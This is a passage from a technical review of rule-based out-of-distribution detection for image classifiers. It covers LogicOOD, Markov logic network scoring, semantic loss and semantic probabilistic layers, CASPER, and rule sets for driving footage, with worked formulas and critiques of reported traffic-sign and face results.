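The fall in AUROC on primates also gives a lower limit on the false alarm rate. When the rules reject an ordinary photograph, it moves to the top of the ranking, where it ties with the rejected OOD images and ranks above the other OOD images. Its contribution to AUROC falls from at most 1 to t/2, so the total loss is at most f(1 − t/2). The loss was 3.7 points, and t is 47.8 points higher than f, so f must be at least 5%. Between 5% and 11% of the ordinary primate photographs therefore broke a rule, compared with at most 0.13% of the traffic signs.

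Even with a perfect fallback score, strict rules would leave the wrongly rejected photographs at the top of the ranking, so by the same expression AUROC could not exceed 1 − f(1 − t/2), which is 96.3% at most. ViM reached 99.59% with no rules. The researchers' suggestion of a feature-based fallback makes sense for fruit, where there are few false alarms, but on primates it could not have matched ViM. That would have taken more accurate concept detectors or less rigid rules.

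### Errors or useful warnings

Every rejection of an ordinary primate photograph is an error by the definition of OOD detection. But 46.8% of these rejected photographs had the wrong class label, compared with 18.6% of all the ordinary photographs, and flagging the mislabeled ones would help anyone who planned to use the label.

Researchers have long treated the two aims separately. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the MSP score for predicting both whether a classifier is wrong and whether an input comes from a different distribution, but treated these as two problems. More recent papers object to judging a detector on the second problem alone. According to *TrustLoRA* (2025), OOD detection "blindly accepts" misclassified inputs from known classes, when a deployed system should accept only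 inputs that it classifies correctly. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) likewise argues that safety-sensitive systems should hand both misclassified and OOD inputs over to a person, and finds that many OOD detectors make misclassifications harder to spot. The best way to find misclassified inputs is to look for a low top probability, whereas the best way to find OOD inputs is to compare how likely each input is under the two distributions. A score designed for one task can therefore make the other harder.

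Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose a measure that covers both. The system has one score for OOD detection and another for confidence in the label, and it accepts an input only if both scores pass their thresholds. Accepting a mislabelled ID input counts against it just as accepting an OOD input does. The measure is the best F1 score over all pairs of thresholds, where

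F1 = 2 × (correctly labelled ID inputs accepted) / (all inputs accepted + all ID inputs)

Under this measure, rejecting the mislabelled primates would raise LogicOOD's score, but rejecting the correctly labelled ones would lower it slightly more. Rejecting ID images that the system would otherwise accept raises F1 only if the share of them with correct labels is below half the current F1, and half of F1 can never exceed 50%. Among the rejected primates, 53.2% had correct labels, so rejecting them would lower F1, and only the OOD images that the rules catch could make up for the loss.

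A user could reasonably weigh the two mistakes differently from how they are weighted in F1. For every 100 ordinary primates that the rules reject, the user avoids about 47 wrong labels and loses about 53 right ones. Rejecting them is worthwhile if acting on a wrong label does more than about 1.14 times as much harm as discarding a right one, as it usually would in a car or a hospital. These rejections therefore seem useful as warnings in safety-critical settings, even though they lower the AUROC.

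The rules miss most misclassifications, though. If between 5% and 11% of the ordinary photographs broke a rule and 46.8% of those had wrong labels, the rules caught about 13% to 27% of all misclassifications. Among the photographs that passed, the error rate was still about 15% to 17%. A more informative test would reject the same number of photographs by low confidence alone and count the wrong labels among them. If that found as many errors, the rules would add little as warnings.

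### Four traffic-sign images

Kirchheim and colleagues use four images to illustrate the explanations the system can give. The table includes the output of the additional detector, which they trained to detect whether an image shows a traffic sign.

| Image | Class and confidence | Colour and shape | Class rule | Sign detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | priority road, 100% | red square | broken | no sign |
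| ID, partly hidden | keep right, 96.35% | yellow square | broken | sign |
| OOD | priority road, 100% | yellow square | satisfied | no sign |
| OOD | keep left, 96.37% | blue circle | satisfied | sign |

For the red square and the partly hidden sign, the system can report the broken rule, but an engineer can't tell from the rule alone which detector was at fault. The colour and shape were right for the partly hidden sign, but the class was wrong. The colour and shape may well be right for the red square too, and the problem is that no sign class fits it.

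The yellow square satisfies the class rule, and the classifier is 100% confident in its prediction, so the MSP score provides no grounds for rejecting the image either. Only the sign detector does. That detector needs example OOD images in training, so the basic version of LogicOOD would probably have accepted the image.

The blue circle passes every check, although the picture shows no traffic sign and the predicted class is wrong. Kirchheim and colleagues point out that the system can at least explain this failure, since the detectors reported the features of a real sign. A person looking at the picture can see why they reported a round blue one. Keep-left signs also carry a white arrow, which the knowledge base doesn't include. To prevent this failure, an engineer could add a rule that requires the arrow, but the rule would need an arrow detector, which would sometimes miss the arrow on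 a real sign.

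## Weighting rules by how reliably they hold

Traffic law fixes the colour of a stop sign, but most useful knowledge has exceptions. People with grey hair are usually not young, but a strict rule saying so would reject every photograph of a young person with grey hair. Richardson and Domingos, in *Markov Logic Networks*, observe that in most domains it is very difficult to find rules that are both informative and always true. They asked four volunteers to describe a university department in logic and got 96 formulas, including the rule that if a student is an author of a paper, so is her adviser. That is typically true, so the rule is worth keeping, but not as a strict one.

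Their solution, the Markov logic network (MLN), gives each rule a numerical weight. A state that breaks a rule becomes less probable instead of impossible, and a larger weight means a bigger drop in probability. Weights also reduce the damage from contradictions. If two experts write contradictory strict rules, the system rejects every input to which both apply, whereas an MLN weighs one rule against the other. Kirchheim and Ortmeier turned this idea into an OOD detector.

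### From weights to probabilities

An MLN gives each possible state z the probability

P(z) = (1/Z) × exp( Σ_i w_i φ_i(z) )

Here w_i is the weight of rule i, and φ_i(z) is 1 if the state satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The normalising constant Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible states, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

*Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic* (Domingos and Lowd, 2019) works through a network with a single rule, "if R then S". If R means "is a stop sign" and S means "is a red octagon", only one of the four possible states breaks the rule, namely a stop sign that is not a red octagon. Its probability is 1/(3e^w + 1), where w is the rule's weight, and each of the other three states has probability e^w/(3e^w + 1). Kirchheim and Ortmeier report a weight of about 4.89 for their stop-sign rule. Since e^4.89 is about 133, the rule-breaking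 state would have a probability of 0.25% and the others 33.25% each, so 99.3% of stop signs would be red octagons. This share would be 50% at a weight of 0, and it approaches 100%, as under a strict rule, as the weight grows.

### Fitting the weights

Kirchheim and Ortmeier learn the weights from ID data alone, choosing those that make the states of the training images as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P(z). Richardson and Domingos give the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight, which is the number of times the data satisfy the rule minus the number expected under the current model. The optimiser raises a weight while the data satisfy the rule more often than the model predicts, and stops when the two counts are equal.

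In the one-rule example, if a share q of the training images satisfies the rule, the best weight is ln(q / (3(1 − q))). For q = 99%, the weight is 3.5. For q = 75%, it is 0, because three of the four states satisfy the rule and random states would therefore satisfy it equally often. For q = 60%, it is −0.69. A negative weight means ordinary inputs break the rule more often than random states would.

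For q = 100% the best weight is infinite. Traffic signs come close to this case, because accurate detectors hardly ever produce an invalid state for a training image. Richardson and Domingos penalise very large weights. Kirchheim and Ortmeier describe no such penalty, but they start every weight at −1 and run the optimiser for only ten epochs, so the value 4.89 may partly reflect when the optimiser stopped.

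A rough calculation supports this. If the state space is the 1,720 states in LogicOOD, 39 of them break the stop-sign rule and 43 are valid. If the other 42 rules had infinite weight, each valid state would be 133 times as probable as each of the 39. The model's predicted share of ordinary images that break the stop-sign rule would then be 39/(39 + 43 × 133), or about 0.68%. In the tests, under 0.5% of ordinary images broke any rule. A full fit would have pushed the weight higher, so it seems unwise to read 4.89 as a precise measure of the rule's reliability.

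### Dropping the normalising constant

The natural outlier score is −P(z), but computing Z means adding up a term for every possible state. That is easy for 1,720 states and hopeless for the 2⁴⁰ states of all the CelebA attributes. Fortunately Z is the same for every input, so dividing by it never changes which of two inputs looks more suspicious. Neither does the exponential, which always increases when its argument does. Kirchheim and Ortmeier drop both:

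D_M(x) = −Σ_i w_i φ_i(x)

Z still matters while the weights are being fitted, because it changes with them.

Only the stop-sign rule's weight is known, so suppose for illustration that all 43 rules have the same weight, 4.89. A valid state satisfies all of them and scores −210.27. A blue stop sign, correctly read, breaks only the stop-sign rule and scores −205.38, and a higher score is more suspicious. The difference of 4.89 comes entirely from that rule, so an engineer can see which rule raised the score and by how much, and can change its weight by hand.

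On traffic signs, the weighted rules alone reach an AUROC of 86.16%, compared with 86.17% for the strict rules alone. The results are nearly equal because each image gets exactly one class label, which makes the rules for the other 42 classes true automatically, so no image can break more than one rule. As long as the weights are positive, every image that breaks a rule ranks above every valid one, just as under strict logic.

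Weights can only change how inputs that break a rule are ranked against each other. This affects AUROC only for pairs in which both the OOD image and the ordinary image break a rule. The rules catch about 72% of the OOD images and reject under 0.5% of the ordinary ones, so such pairs make up less than 0.4% of the total. Under strict logic these pairs are tied and each counts as half, so weighting could change the AUROC by at most about 0.2 points in either direction. Weights can help more when one input can break several rules, or when ordinary inputs often break rules.

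### Multiplying by the score of an ordinary detector

Rules say nothing about an OOD image that happens to have a valid state, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier combine the MLN with an ordinary detector D. Detectors use very different scales, so they first convert D's score into the probability that a random ID input X would score at least as high:

p_D(D(x)) = P(D(X) ≥ D(x))

A typical input gets a value near 0.5, and an input more suspicious than 99% of ordinary ones gets 0.01. To compute this, they fit a generalised extreme value distribution, a family of curves with adjustable tails, to D's scores on ID data. The combined score is the product:

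D'(x) = D_M(x) × p_D(D(x))

With the illustrative weights, a valid sign gets −210.27 × 0.5 = −105.1 if its neural score is typical and −210.27 × 0.01 = −2.1 if its neural score is very unusual. The second result is closer to zero, so the sign is correctly treated as more suspicious.

However, the rule itself has little influence here. A blue stop sign with a typical neural score of 0.5 gets a final score of −205.38 × 0.5 = −102.7. A valid sign gets the same final score if its neural score is 0.488. Breaking the rule would therefore move the blue stop sign past only about 1% of ordinary signs. This and the rest of this subsection follow from the formula as printed and are not findings that Kirchheim and Ortmeier report.

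The problem comes from dropping the exponential, which is harmless when the MLN is used alone but not when its score is multiplied by a second one. If the score kept the exponential and dropped only Z, it would be −exp(Σ_i w_i φ_i(x)) × p_D(D(x)). Breaking the stop-sign rule would then divide the product by 133. The blue stop sign would get the same score as a valid sign with a neural value of 0.5/133, or about 0.004, and would rank as more suspicious than over 99% of ordinary signs.

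The reported results fit this second version better. With 43 equal weights, the printed formula changes the product by one part in 43, which could raise AUROC by at most about 1.7 points if the normalised scores are spread evenly. Yet adding the MLN raised the AUROC of one weak detector, SHE, from 84.13% to 95.04%. If a broken rule always outweighed the neural score, about 72% of the OOD images would rank almost perfectly and the rest would rank as well as they do with SHE alone, giving an AUROC of roughly 95.6%. The same calculation for another detector, ReAct, gives 99.1%, and the reported figure is 99.09%. Very unequal weights or unevenly spread scores could perhaps produce similar numbers, so this evidence is not conclusive.

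Negative weights cause a different problem. If the weights of the satisfied rules add up to a negative number, D_M is positive. If D_M is +2, for example, an input with a typical neural value of 0.5 scores 1.0, while one with a very unusual value of 0.01 scores 0.02. The more unusual input gets the less suspicious score, which reverses the neural detector's ranking.

Richardson and Domingos point out that a rule with a negative weight can be replaced by its negation, with the sign of the weight reversed. This fixes the problem because the probabilities stay the same but every weight becomes non-negative, so D_M can never be positive. Keeping the exponential would also work, since −exp(…) is always negative. Two equivalent ways of writing the same MLN can give different combined rankings, which is itself a reason to distrust the printed product.

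### Results on traffic signs

The table shows averages over ten seeds and eight OOD sets.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, no rules | 99.80% | 0.86% |
| Strict logic + ensemble | 99.85% | 0.48% |
| MLN + ensemble | 99.89% | 0.54% |

On a test set of 12,630 ordinary signs, these FPR95 values correspond to about 109, 61 and 68 false alarms. The rules clearly help, but weighting them adds almost nothing on this dataset, where the gap between strict and weighted rules is smaller than the standard error of either figure.

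Kirchheim and Ortmeier call the improvement over the ensemble numerically small but statistically significant, with a large effect size (Cohen's d of about 1.27). Cohen's d divides a difference by the spread of the results, and here the results vary very little between seeds, so a large d mostly indicates that the gain is consistent. The AUROC gain is only 0.09 points, but it removes almost half of the ensemble's remaining ranking errors. False alarms fall by more than a third, which could matter for a car that passes thousands of signs. As with LogicOOD, though, the test included no set of altered signs, where the rules should help most.

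The gain from the rules also depends on the distribution used to normalise the scores. In the ablation, the MLN with the ensemble reaches 99.88% with a generalised extreme value distribution. It reaches 99.76% with a uniform distribution, 99.07% with a normal one, 98.67% with a generalised normal one and 98.60% with a log-normal one, all below the 99.80% of the ensemble without rules. Choosing the log-normal over the generalised extreme value distribution thus lowers the result by 1.28 points, 16 times the 0.08 points that the rules add at best. A useful check would be to rank each new score among the scores of held-out ID images, which requires no choice of distribution.

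Without normalisation, combining the rules with either the ensemble or ViM gives 86.16%, exactly the figure for the rules alone. This is hard to reconcile with the product formula as printed. The ensemble's raw score is negative, and the product of two negative numbers would be largest for the most ordinary images, which should reverse the ranking.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier also varied the number of rules. With only a few, the MLN does barely better than guessing, and performance rises steadily as they add more. We should expect this when an image can break only the rule for its own class, since each new rule catches a separate group of images. The MLN's 36 points of AUROC above chance average about 0.84 points per rule. The stop-sign rule contributes noticeably more than the others, probably because the classifier labels many of the unrelated pictures as stop signs.

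Checking all 43 rules takes several milliseconds per batch on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. For batches of more than 128 images, the neural networks take up most of the running time, and the time spent checking rules stays constant. A car that handles one image at a time can't spread that time over a batch, although several milliseconds may still be acceptable.

### Results on faces

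CelebA is a better test of the weights because no law governs how human attributes combine. Kirchheim and Ortmeier used an algorithm to choose five rules from data, including that everyone is young and that anyone wearing heavy makeup has grey hair.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict logic | 51.06% | 91.64% |
| MLN | 84.13% | 41.63% |
| Ensemble, no rules | 83.43% | 43.09% |
| Strict logic + ensemble | 54.46% | 76.55% |
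| MLN + ensemble | 90.42% | 24.84% |
| Mahalanobis | 95.12% | 17.77% |
| MLN + Mahalanobis | 96.01% | 14.17% |

The jump from 51% to 84% is the strongest result in favour of weighting, but the comparison is not quite fair. Nobody would write "everyone is young" as a strict rule, because it rejects every face that the detector classifies as older. By the two-outcome formula for AUROC, the strict rules rejected only about 2 percentage points more of the OOD images than of the faces. The experiment shows that weighting can make use of rules that are often false, but not that weighted rules would beat a strict set carefully chosen by a person.

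A false rule can also be useful if its weight is negative. Few people who wear heavy makeup have grey hair, so ordinary faces probably break the makeup rule often, and fitting may well give it a negative weight. Breaking the rule would then lower the outlier score. Kirchheim and Ortmeier note that weights can be negative, but they don't report the weights for CelebA. If several are negative, CelebA is the dataset where the sign problem in the product is most likely to occur.

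It is also unclear how much of the result comes from logic. The five rules mention only six yes-or-no attributes (young, male, heavy makeup, lipstick, grey hair and no beard), which can combine in 64 ways. With 150,000 training images, one could count how often each combination occurs and treat the rare ones as suspicious. Comparing this rule-free method with the MLN would show whether the rules contribute anything beyond the attribute detectors.

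Mahalanobis distance alone beats the MLN by 11 points. Adding the MLN to it gains another 0.89 points, which is less than the standard error of either result (1.18 and 0.94 points). If the accompanying drop in FPR95 is real, the combination would wrongly reject about 1,800 fewer of the 50,000 test faces, a worthwhile improvement. Paired comparisons across the ten seeds could settle whether it is real, but the only significance test for an MLN gain is on traffic signs.

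### Other detectors and other networks

Kirchheim and Ortmeier combined the MLN with eight detectors, including SHE, DICE, and ReAct. SHE compares an input's features with a stored average for the predicted class, DICE keeps only part of the network's internal signals, and ReAct replaces unusually strong signals.

| Detector | Signs, alone | Signs, with MLN | Faces, alone | Faces, with MLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
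| MSP | 98.96% | 99.60% | 48.68% | 60.72% |
| Ensemble | 99.80% | 99.88% | 83.43% | 90.42% |
| Energy | 99.05% | 99.50% | 45.24% | 73.89% |
| DICE | 99.04% | 99.50% | 46.83% | 74.98% |
| SHE | 84.13% | 95.04% | 39.78% | 71.54% |
| ReAct | 96.85% | 99.09% | 44.84% | 72.06% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.23% | 99.72% | 95.12% | 96.01% |
| ViM | 99.47% | 99.80% | 84.94% | 91.75% |

The MLN improves every detector on both datasets, and Kirchheim and Ortmeier conclude that the rules supply information that the neural scores lack. That seems right for traffic signs. On faces, though, five of the eight combinations do worse than the MLN alone, which scores 84.13%. The detectors in those five all score below 50% on their own, so they tend to rank real faces as more suspicious than OOD images. Adding the MLN raises SHE from 39.78% to 71.54%, but anyone with these rules would do better to leave SHE out. They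 could not easily know this without OOD images to test on.

On traffic signs, the MLN lowers the ensemble's FPR95 with all four network types. It falls from 10.1% to 8.3% with ResNet-18, from 3.9% to 2.9% with ConvNeXt Tiny, from 0.85% to 0.54% with WideResNet-40 and from 0.28% to 0.17% with a vision transformer. As the networks improve, the absolute reduction shrinks, but the relative reduction grows from under a fifth to almost two fifths. The rules alone also improve, from 81.9% to 90.3% AUROC. In this experiment, the rules therefore remain useful with stronger networks, although there are fewer errors left to correct.

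### Learning from violations that never occur

No one seems to have independently replicated these results or built a 2026 detector that extends the MLN approach. The closest recent work, *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026), also starts from rules that people supply. It trains small networks to predict whether an input satisfies each rule, instead of giving each rule a weight. These networks use the features behind the concept labels, so they can draw on information that a predicted state discards, such as a colour that was almost orange.

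The traffic-sign weights are hard to fit because ordinary data contain almost no rule violations to learn from. Ascárate and colleagues create violations by combining features from different images. For the stop-sign rule, one could pair the class features of a real stop sign with the colour features of a blue sign, then use the rule to label the result "broken". They report that their method detects rule violations better than a baseline that treats the concepts as independent. But a single network trained on the same artificial cases, without the rule's step-by-step structure, performs almost as well, so most of the benefit comes from the added violations.

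## Forcing predictions to obey the rules

LogicOOD and the MLN treat a broken rule as evidence that something is wrong with the input, and they don't change the detectors' predictions. Much other research on rules and neural networks tries to prevent broken rules instead. Semantic loss penalises a network during training for predictions that break the rules, while a semantic probabilistic layer makes such predictions impossible. Both methods depend on the total probability that the network assigns to valid states, which could also serve as a warning about unusual inputs.

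### A penalty and a layer

Let q(y | x) be the probability that the network assigns to state y for input x before any rules apply. If the network predicts each property independently, q(y | x) is the product of the separate probabilities. Adding it up over the valid states gives

Z(x) = Σ_{valid y} q(y | x)

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define semantic loss, up to a constant factor, as

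L(x) = −log Z(x)

The loss is 0 when all the probability is on valid states, and it grows without limit as Z approaches 0. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the ordinary one. Computing it requires no labels, so training can also use unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues prove that no other function satisfies their list of axioms, one of which is that a stricter rule can never lower the loss. That axiom implies that two logically equivalent versions of a rule always give the same loss. Methods that use degrees of truth lack this property, so their results can depend on how the rule is written.

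The layer comes from Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. It replaces the network's usual output with

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here c(x, y) is 1 if the state is valid and 0 if it isn't. The layer gives invalid states zero probability and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. If the network predicts the properties independently, the layer's normalising constant is the same Z whose logarithm appears in semantic loss. The layer acts on every prediction, whereas the semantic loss penalty acts only during training, so a network trained with the penalty can still break a rule later.

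### What the layer does to a blue stop sign

Suppose three yes-or-no detectors look at a blue stop sign and give a probability of 0.95 to "stop sign", 0.10 to "red" and 0.90 to "octagon". If these are independent, the most probable of the eight states is an octagonal stop sign that is not red, at 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%. That state breaks the stop-sign rule, so LogicOOD would reject the image. Five states satisfy the rule:

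| Stop sign | Red | Octagon | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.0855 | 63.1% |
| no | no | yes | 0.0405 | 29.9% |
| no | no | no | 0.0045 | 3.3% |
| no | yes | yes | 0.0045 | 3.3% |
| no | yes | no | 0.0005 | 0.4% |

The valid states hold 0.1355 of the probability, which gives a semantic loss of about 2.0 with natural logarithms. For an ordinary stop sign with probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.97, the valid states would hold 0.95 of the probability and the loss would be 0.05.

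The layer's top answer is "red octagonal stop sign", at about 63%. The probability of red has risen from 10% to 67%, although the colour detector found hardly any evidence of red. Dividing by Z has hidden the contradiction that an out-of-distribution detector would have reported, so someone who sees only this output would probably take the picture for an ordinary stop sign in poor light.

Semantic loss would push the network in the same direction if the image were in the unlabelled training data. Raising the logit for "red" increases Z at a rate of 0.077 per unit, while lowering the logit for "stop sign" increases it at 0.043, so the loss would push hardest towards calling the blue sign red.

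### Repairing or flagging

A rule can be broken because a detector misread an ordinary input or because the detectors correctly read a strange one. Repairing the prediction makes sense in the first case and flagging the input makes sense in the second, but the broken rule alone isn't enough to tell which case it is. A layer might well have repaired the predictions for many of the correctly classified primate photographs that LogicOOD rejected. On the blue stop sign, the layer overrides the one detector output that exposed the problem.

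A system could do both by computing Z before dividing by it, rejecting inputs for which Z is very low, and repairing the predictions for the rest. If every detector were certain, Z would be 1 for a valid state and 0 for an invalid one, as in the strict check. When detectors are less certain, Z reflects their confidence, which is lost in a predicted state. For the traffic-sign rules, Z is a sum of only 43 products, each multiplying the probability of a class by the probabilities of its prescribed colour and shape. Computing it from the outputs of existing detectors would take almost no computation.

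No published detector seems to use Z or semantic loss as its outlier score. The most similar score is Kirchheim and Ortmeier's MLN score, which allows for unreliable rules but treats the detectors' outputs as certain, whereas Z treats the rules as certain and allows for uncertain outputs. Z would be easy to test on their traffic-sign networks, where it seems at least as promising as strict logic.

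The formulas give two reasons for caution about Z, though nobody appears to have tested them. First, Z can be low either because the predictions contradict the rules or because the detectors are unsure. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.60, for example, produce a valid predicted state but a Z of only 0.39. This might even help detection, since unsure detectors are a warning sign too, but it makes the reason for an alarm less clear. Second, Z has the same blind spot as the strict check. If the network gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.05, Z is at least 0.95 whatever the colour and shape.

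Training also affects Z. Semantic loss pushes Z towards 1 on the training images, and Z may then be high on strange images too. Training through the layer can instead leave Z low on ordinary images. Ahmed and colleagues maximise the probability of the correct state after renormalisation, so only the division of probability among valid states counts. Suppose that for an ordinary stop sign the network gives "stop sign" 0.999, "red" 0.10 and "octagon" 0.90. The colour is badly wrong and Z is about 0.09, but the layer gives the correct state 98.9%, so further training would do little to correct the colour or raise Z. It seems safer to train the detectors on concept labels alone and add the layer afterwards.

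Ahmed and colleagues also describe a version of the layer designed to save computation. It assigns probability only to valid states from the start, so it has no Z to read.

### A consistent output can still be wrong

The layer guarantees that its output satisfies the rules for every input, including OOD ones, but not that the output is correct. Ahmed and colleagues tested both methods on three tasks where a valid answer is hard to produce: finding the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with missing edges, predicting how a person ranks four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others, and finding the minimum-weight path across a 12 × 12 map from the game Warcraft II. The table gives the share of valid answers, followed by the share that match the correct answer exactly.

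| Task | Plain network | Semantic loss | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 7.0% / 5.6% | 75.2% / 28.5% | 100% / 37.6% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% / 1.0% | 69.8% / 15.0% | 100% / 20.8% |
| Warcraft route | 56.9% / 55.0% | 61.2% / 59.4% | 100% / 78.2% |

The layer does best on every task, and its rules clearly help it find correct answers as well as valid ones. But 62% of its grid paths are valid and wrong. The gap between validity and correctness is wider on eight datasets of gene functions, whose labels form a hierarchy like that of the primates. Every prediction obeyed the hierarchy, but only 1.9% to 8.0% were exactly right, depending on the dataset. Exact match is a harsh measure when there are so many labels, and the inexact Warcraft routes had total weights close to the minimum. Still, validity is weak evidence of correctness here, even though all the test inputs were of the same kind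 as the training data.

A low semantic loss is weak evidence too. Mendez-Lucero, Bojorquez Gallardo and Belle (2024) point out in *Semantic Objective Functions* that the loss reaches zero once all the probability is on valid states, even if it is all on one of them. They trained models on the rule that exactly one of two statements is true. A model that started with nearly all its probability on one valid state stayed there under semantic loss, whereas their own loss functions spread the probability evenly over both valid states. For a single photograph, we usually want one confident answer, so the even spread is not obviously better. But a model that took the reasoning shortcut of never reporting a stop sign would also have zero loss.

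The guarantee also depends on the rules being correct. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), who use language models to write the constraints in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, note that a mistaken constraint strictly limits what the layer can predict, but only biases a model trained with semantic loss. If the rule requires stop signs to be red, the layer can never report a faded pink one, however many labelled examples it trains on. With semantic loss, enough labelled examples could outweigh the rule.

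### The cost of richer rules

Adding up the valid states one by one soon becomes impossible, so both methods first compile the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The stop-sign rule becomes "either not a stop sign, or a red octagonal stop sign". These alternatives exclude each other, so Z = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.1355. The circuit doesn't need to list the four states without a stop sign. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) emphasises that the running time is linear in the size of the circuit, but the circuit can be enormous, and for the 12 × 12 Warcraft maps its size was about 10 billion.

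For continuous quantities such as position, Z is an integral instead of a sum. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) presents a layer that enforces rules made of linear inequalities, for example that a predicted walking route must avoid buildings. Computing the integral is #P-hard in general. The layer does the hard part of the computation once, before training, and reuses the result for every input, but the amount of computation still grows with the number of dimensions and the complexity of the forbidden regions.

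*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids computing Z. Its layer goes through the properties in an order that the user chooses and gives each one the network's most probable value among those the rules allow, given the earlier choices. On 30 × 30 Warcraft maps, all of CASPER's routes were valid and 12.1% were optimal, while 6.4% of the plain network's routes were valid and 5.1% were optimal. The semantic probabilistic layer exceeded the time limit of five seconds per training example. It also timed out on the 12 × 12 maps that Ahmed and colleagues had handled, but Konathala and colleagues encoded the route rules differently, so the timeouts may be partly due to the encoding.

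The tradeoff for CASPER's speed is that the order in which the user ranks class, colour and shape determines which detector's output the layer changes. In the blue stop sign example, if the user puts the class first, the layer keeps "stop sign" and changes the colour to red. If colour and shape come first, the same detector probabilities lead it to keep "not red" and "octagon" and output that the object is not a stop sign.

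Compiling rules for CASPER can still be slow, because the worst-case time grows exponentially with the conflict width. This is the largest number of earlier properties that any one property depends on, directly or through later ones. The sign rules are easy to compile because colour and shape each depend only on the class, so the width is 1. With 43 classes, each further unit of width would multiply the worst-case time by 43. If rules tied all 40 CelebA attributes together, that time would scale with 2⁴⁰.

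CASPER found the optimal route on the 12 × 12 maps 78.3% of the time when added to an already trained network, almost as often as when it was also part of training (78.7%). Training with the layer and then removing it gave 57.8%, slightly below the plain network's 59.7%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from correcting the output, which supports the idea of keeping the original detectors, then checking their predictions for contradictions and repairing them.

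Even with richer rules, a network does not always need a special layer to obey them. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated artificial tasks with adjustable rules. With two clauses per yes-or-no output, a plain network broke the rules on 10.5% of inputs. An exact solver that replaced each invalid prediction with the nearest valid one raised accuracy by 3.9 points, while CCN+, a built-in correction layer, raised it by about 1.0. With four clauses per output, the solver raised accuracy by 1.6 points and CCN+ lowered it by about as much, although that loss was close to the margin of error. For numerical outputs, another correction layer timed out during compilation on the denser rule sets, while the solver handled all of them. The study did not include semantic loss or semantic probabilistic layers.

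The most accurate method on the yes-or-no tasks was not given the rules. It predicted the outputs one at a time, using the earlier outputs to predict each new one. It gained 7.5 points and broke the rules on only 1.1% of inputs. The rules also helped less when there was more training data. The solver's gain fell from 6.1 points with 400 training examples to 1.7 with 16,000.

That helps accuracy on ordinary inputs but probably hurts OOD detection. A model that predicts the colour after predicting "stop sign" was trained only on red stop signs, so it may well predict red for a blue one. The contradiction would then disappear even though no rule was enforced. This is another reason to use separate detectors for a rule check.

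### Guarantees for anomaly detectors

*Provable Guarantees for Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection through Logical Constraints* (Katzke, Lutz and colleagues, 2024) proposes building rules into the anomaly detector itself. Existing verification tools can prove or disprove that a trained network has some property, but they usually offer no way to repair a network that lacks it. The paper proposes extending MultiplexNet, an output layer for rules written as a list of alternatives. For each alternative, the layer transforms the network's output to satisfy it, and a learned selector chooses among the results, so the final output always obeys the rule. The original MultiplexNet restricts only outputs, and the extension would cover relations between inputs and outputs.

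The planned first test uses a survey in which people accepted or rejected recommendations to grant subsidies to fictional job-seekers. The anomalies to detect are unexpected reactions. One constraint makes the network predict a high acceptance rate whenever the recommendation favours a strong candidate. A rejection of such a recommendation would then stand out as an anomaly, even if the training data contained many similar rejections.

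This design avoids the conflict between repairing and flagging because the rule constrains what the network expects and leaves the observed reaction untouched. The guarantee covers only that expectation, which is narrower than the title may suggest. It does not ensure that every anomaly crosses the alarm threshold or that the rule describes real people. If many participants think strong candidates need no subsidy, the constraint will reliably produce false alarms. The paper presents a plan, including a later test on chemical process data, and reports no experimental results. Large rule sets could also be a problem because the layer needs a separate transformation for each alternative. The stop-sign rule needs two, but Ahmed and colleagues estimate that their route-finding rules would need trillions.

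## Checking scenes, video and manufactured parts

Unlike a traffic sign, which has one class, one colour and one shape, a street scene contains many objects, and the objects, their positions and their actions change from frame to frame. Developers have also written rules for driving footage, medical recordings and factory products, but mostly to catch a network's mistakes rather than OOD inputs specifically, which makes the alarms harder to interpret.

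Suppose a monitor raises an alarm because an object's label has changed from cyclist to pedestrian. The right response depends on the cause. If the scene is unlike the training data, perhaps because of thick fog, the car should slow down. If the network made a one-frame mistake in an ordinary scene, the car can keep the earlier label. If the cyclist really got off the bicycle, which is rare but legitimate, the car should accept the new label.

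### Driving scenes

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 rules for 22 driving videos from Oxford, each about eight minutes long. Annotators had already drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights and given each box some of 41 labels for the kind of agent, its actions and its location. Of the rules, 214 state that two labels exclude each other, such as red and green for a traffic light. Another 27 restrict who can do what, such as "if something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The last two require every box to have an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. The rules allow only about five million of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels. Each rule concerns a single box in a single frame, so none of them compares two objects or two moments.

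The researchers wrote an initial set of rules by hand, removed those that followed from others, and then removed every rule that any human label in the dataset broke. They also left out rules like "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real pedestrians don't always. As a result, a correctly labelled box never causes an alarm on this footage.

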